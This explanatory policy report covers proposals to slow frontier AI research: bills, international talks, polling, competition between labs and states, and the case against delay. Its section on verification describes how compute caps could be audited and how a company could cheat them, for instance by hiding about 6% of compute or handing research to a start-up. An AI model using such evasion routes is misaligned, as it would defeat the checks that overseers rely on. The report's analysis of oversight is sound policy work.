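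AI could advance a long way while Congress passes a law, even if Congress moves quickly by its own standards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes how Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, seven weeks after the first draft of its provisions. *The FRONTIER Act* provides for licensed organisations to verify what developers do. Introducing a bill is only the first step towards a law, and if AI progress became ten times faster, those seven weeks would bring as much progress as about 16 months did before.

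California's SB 27, which a state senator introduced in December 2026, is the bill that goes furthest in limiting the pace of AI research. From April 2027, it would cap research compute and make companies wait before using a new model in AI research. The bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the wait blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) because the cap would slow research immediately and the wait would slow a later takeoff.

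They also see a large loophole. The limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and better algorithms may already let a new model below that threshold beat the older, larger ones that the wait would allow. A company could then do its research with small models and barely slow down. The bill may also come too late, since Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that matches the best human researchers is May 2027. It is also uncertain whether the bill will pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that up to June 2026 the strictest state bills had made little progress, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

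| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Limit on the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Over | Stopped some training for days or weeks |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary experiment | Small |
| California's disclosure law, SB 53 | In force | None |
| New York's disclosure law, the RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None |
| Federal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Proposal in an essay | Moderate, and larger in a takeoff |
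| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in Congress | Mainly outside checks |
| California's SB 27 | Introduced in the state legislature | Possibly large, but details missing |

### Talks between governments

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

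An incident channel could stop a dangerous misunderstanding, and the dialogue gives the two governments a place to negotiate a limit on the speed of AI research. Neither has announced such a limit or a way to verify one.

Britain wants a wider agreement. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The plan would not limit the speed of AI development, though independent checks would make such a limit easier to enforce. Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law, so a takeoff in 2027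 could happen before either is in place.

### What the public wants

Polls show that many Americans want slower AI progress. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival.

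Politicians who want to slow AI can therefore expect support from voters of both parties. But people who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast may not care enough to change their vote, and these questions did not require them to choose between a slowdown and either cheaper medicine or a lead over China. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous, so pressure for an international limit may come mostly from the more nervous regions.

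### Rival companies

Many AI leaders say they would slow down if the others did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down alone loses its position and may not make the world any safer.

Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose a company is three months ahead of a rival that never waits, and loses a day of its lead for each day it waits. Waiting 75 days each round would use up the lead in the second round, while waiting 14 days would use it up in the seventh. This overstates the loss, since research continues during a wait, but the difference may explain why Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own and wants a law for the rest. Häggström objects that a company that might destroy the world should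 take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

The companies can't easily solve this by agreeing among themselves. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

Amodei also believes in a "race to the top", in which one company's safety practices help it recruit and its competitors copy them. This may work for a practice that requires little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report. It works less well for slowing down, because a company that copies the delay gives up part of the lead that makes it attractive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's attempt to lead pushes its competitors to go faster.

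### Rival states

A national law would hold all American companies to the same rule but would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei gives this as a reason not to stop altogether, since democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If Chinese models trail by the seven months that Epoch AI estimated, the four-month delay from a 60-day wait would use up a little more than half of the American lead. American companies could therefore wait a modest time and stay ahead even if China does not slow down, but they would lose their lead if they delayed for several years. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, so he would pause AI R&D as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international agreement.

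America's lead over China may be better measured in compute than in months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that this will matter more as AI takes over research. If both countries spent 64% of their compute on improving AI and America alone then cut its share to 15%, it would still have about twice as much research compute as China.

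But American compute belongs to several companies. If four of them divided it equally and China put all of its own into one project, each would have about half as much research compute as the Chinese project. Parrack considers this objection, along with the possibility that export controls fail.

Slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones somewhat. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues note in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that Chinese developers train their models partly on the output of American models and could steal American algorithms, so a US slowdown would leave them less to copy. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because Chinese companies also do their own research.

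Military demand makes restraint harder. Chan and colleagues warn that a takeoff could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare, and that a rival who feared this might threaten or take preemptive action. Armed forces already want more autonomous systems. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the Pentagon aims to have a new command for its drone efforts running by October 2027. A government that sees AI as a weapon may exempt its own projects from a slowdown and keep them secret, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

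### Checking that others have slowed down

Rivals will accept a limit only if they can tell whether the others obey it. A delay in using a new model for research is hard to check from outside, because a company may use the model for safety tests or customer service on the same chips that could run research, so someone has to see what the model is doing. Amodei therefore regards evaluators inside the companies, with roughly the same access as employees, as the key to verifying any slowdown. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

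Under a compute cap, companies would log every job on their chips with its size, user, model and purpose, and an auditor would check the log. In the supplements to the same proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method would not work against a company determined to cheat. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a developer limited to 15% could secretly use 21%, or 40% more than the rule allows, which would weaken a slowdown but not defeat it.

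SB 27 would not require independent checks of compute reports until October 2028, eighteen months after its limits begin. Lifland and colleagues also worry that a large developer could let a start-up do the research with its newest model and then obtain the results. Checking another country's compliance is even harder, because its government can refuse to admit inspectors. Chan and colleagues recommend developing verification methods now, because negotiators would have no time to invent them during a takeoff.

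### The case against slowing down

Delaying AI could also harm people. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares deciding when to build superintelligence to deciding when to have heart surgery. The patient can risk dying on the operating table now or live with a smaller risk that adds up every day. Waiting makes sense if a better surgeon may arrive soon, but the patient should not wait indefinitely.

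About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths and an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, a one-year delay would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points to save lives on balance. The real threshold is probably lower, because AI would not prevent every death immediately and this rough calculation ignores future generations. A delay therefore makes sense to people who think the risk is high and that a year of safety research would reduce it substantially, but not to people who think the risk is tiny.

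The benefit of a delay also depends on its timing. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to show how powerful ones might go wrong. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) objects to halting progress and later resuming it from a worse position, but is more open to adjusting its speed. Leicht complains that nobody has settled what pacing means, so governments under pressure may adopt a badly designed version.

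Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the power to slow AI could use it to hold back every company except a favoured one. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon illustrates this concern. Anthropic sought assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel declaration was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's declaration.

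Amodei wants a well-defined procedure so that the government cannot block a model arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but would still rather trust the government than let companies judge their own risks. The leaked Anthropic bill would have protected companies better by making the government prove its case in court. But evidence of an imminent catastrophe may not exist until it is too late to prevent it, and a company could continue its research while the court decided.
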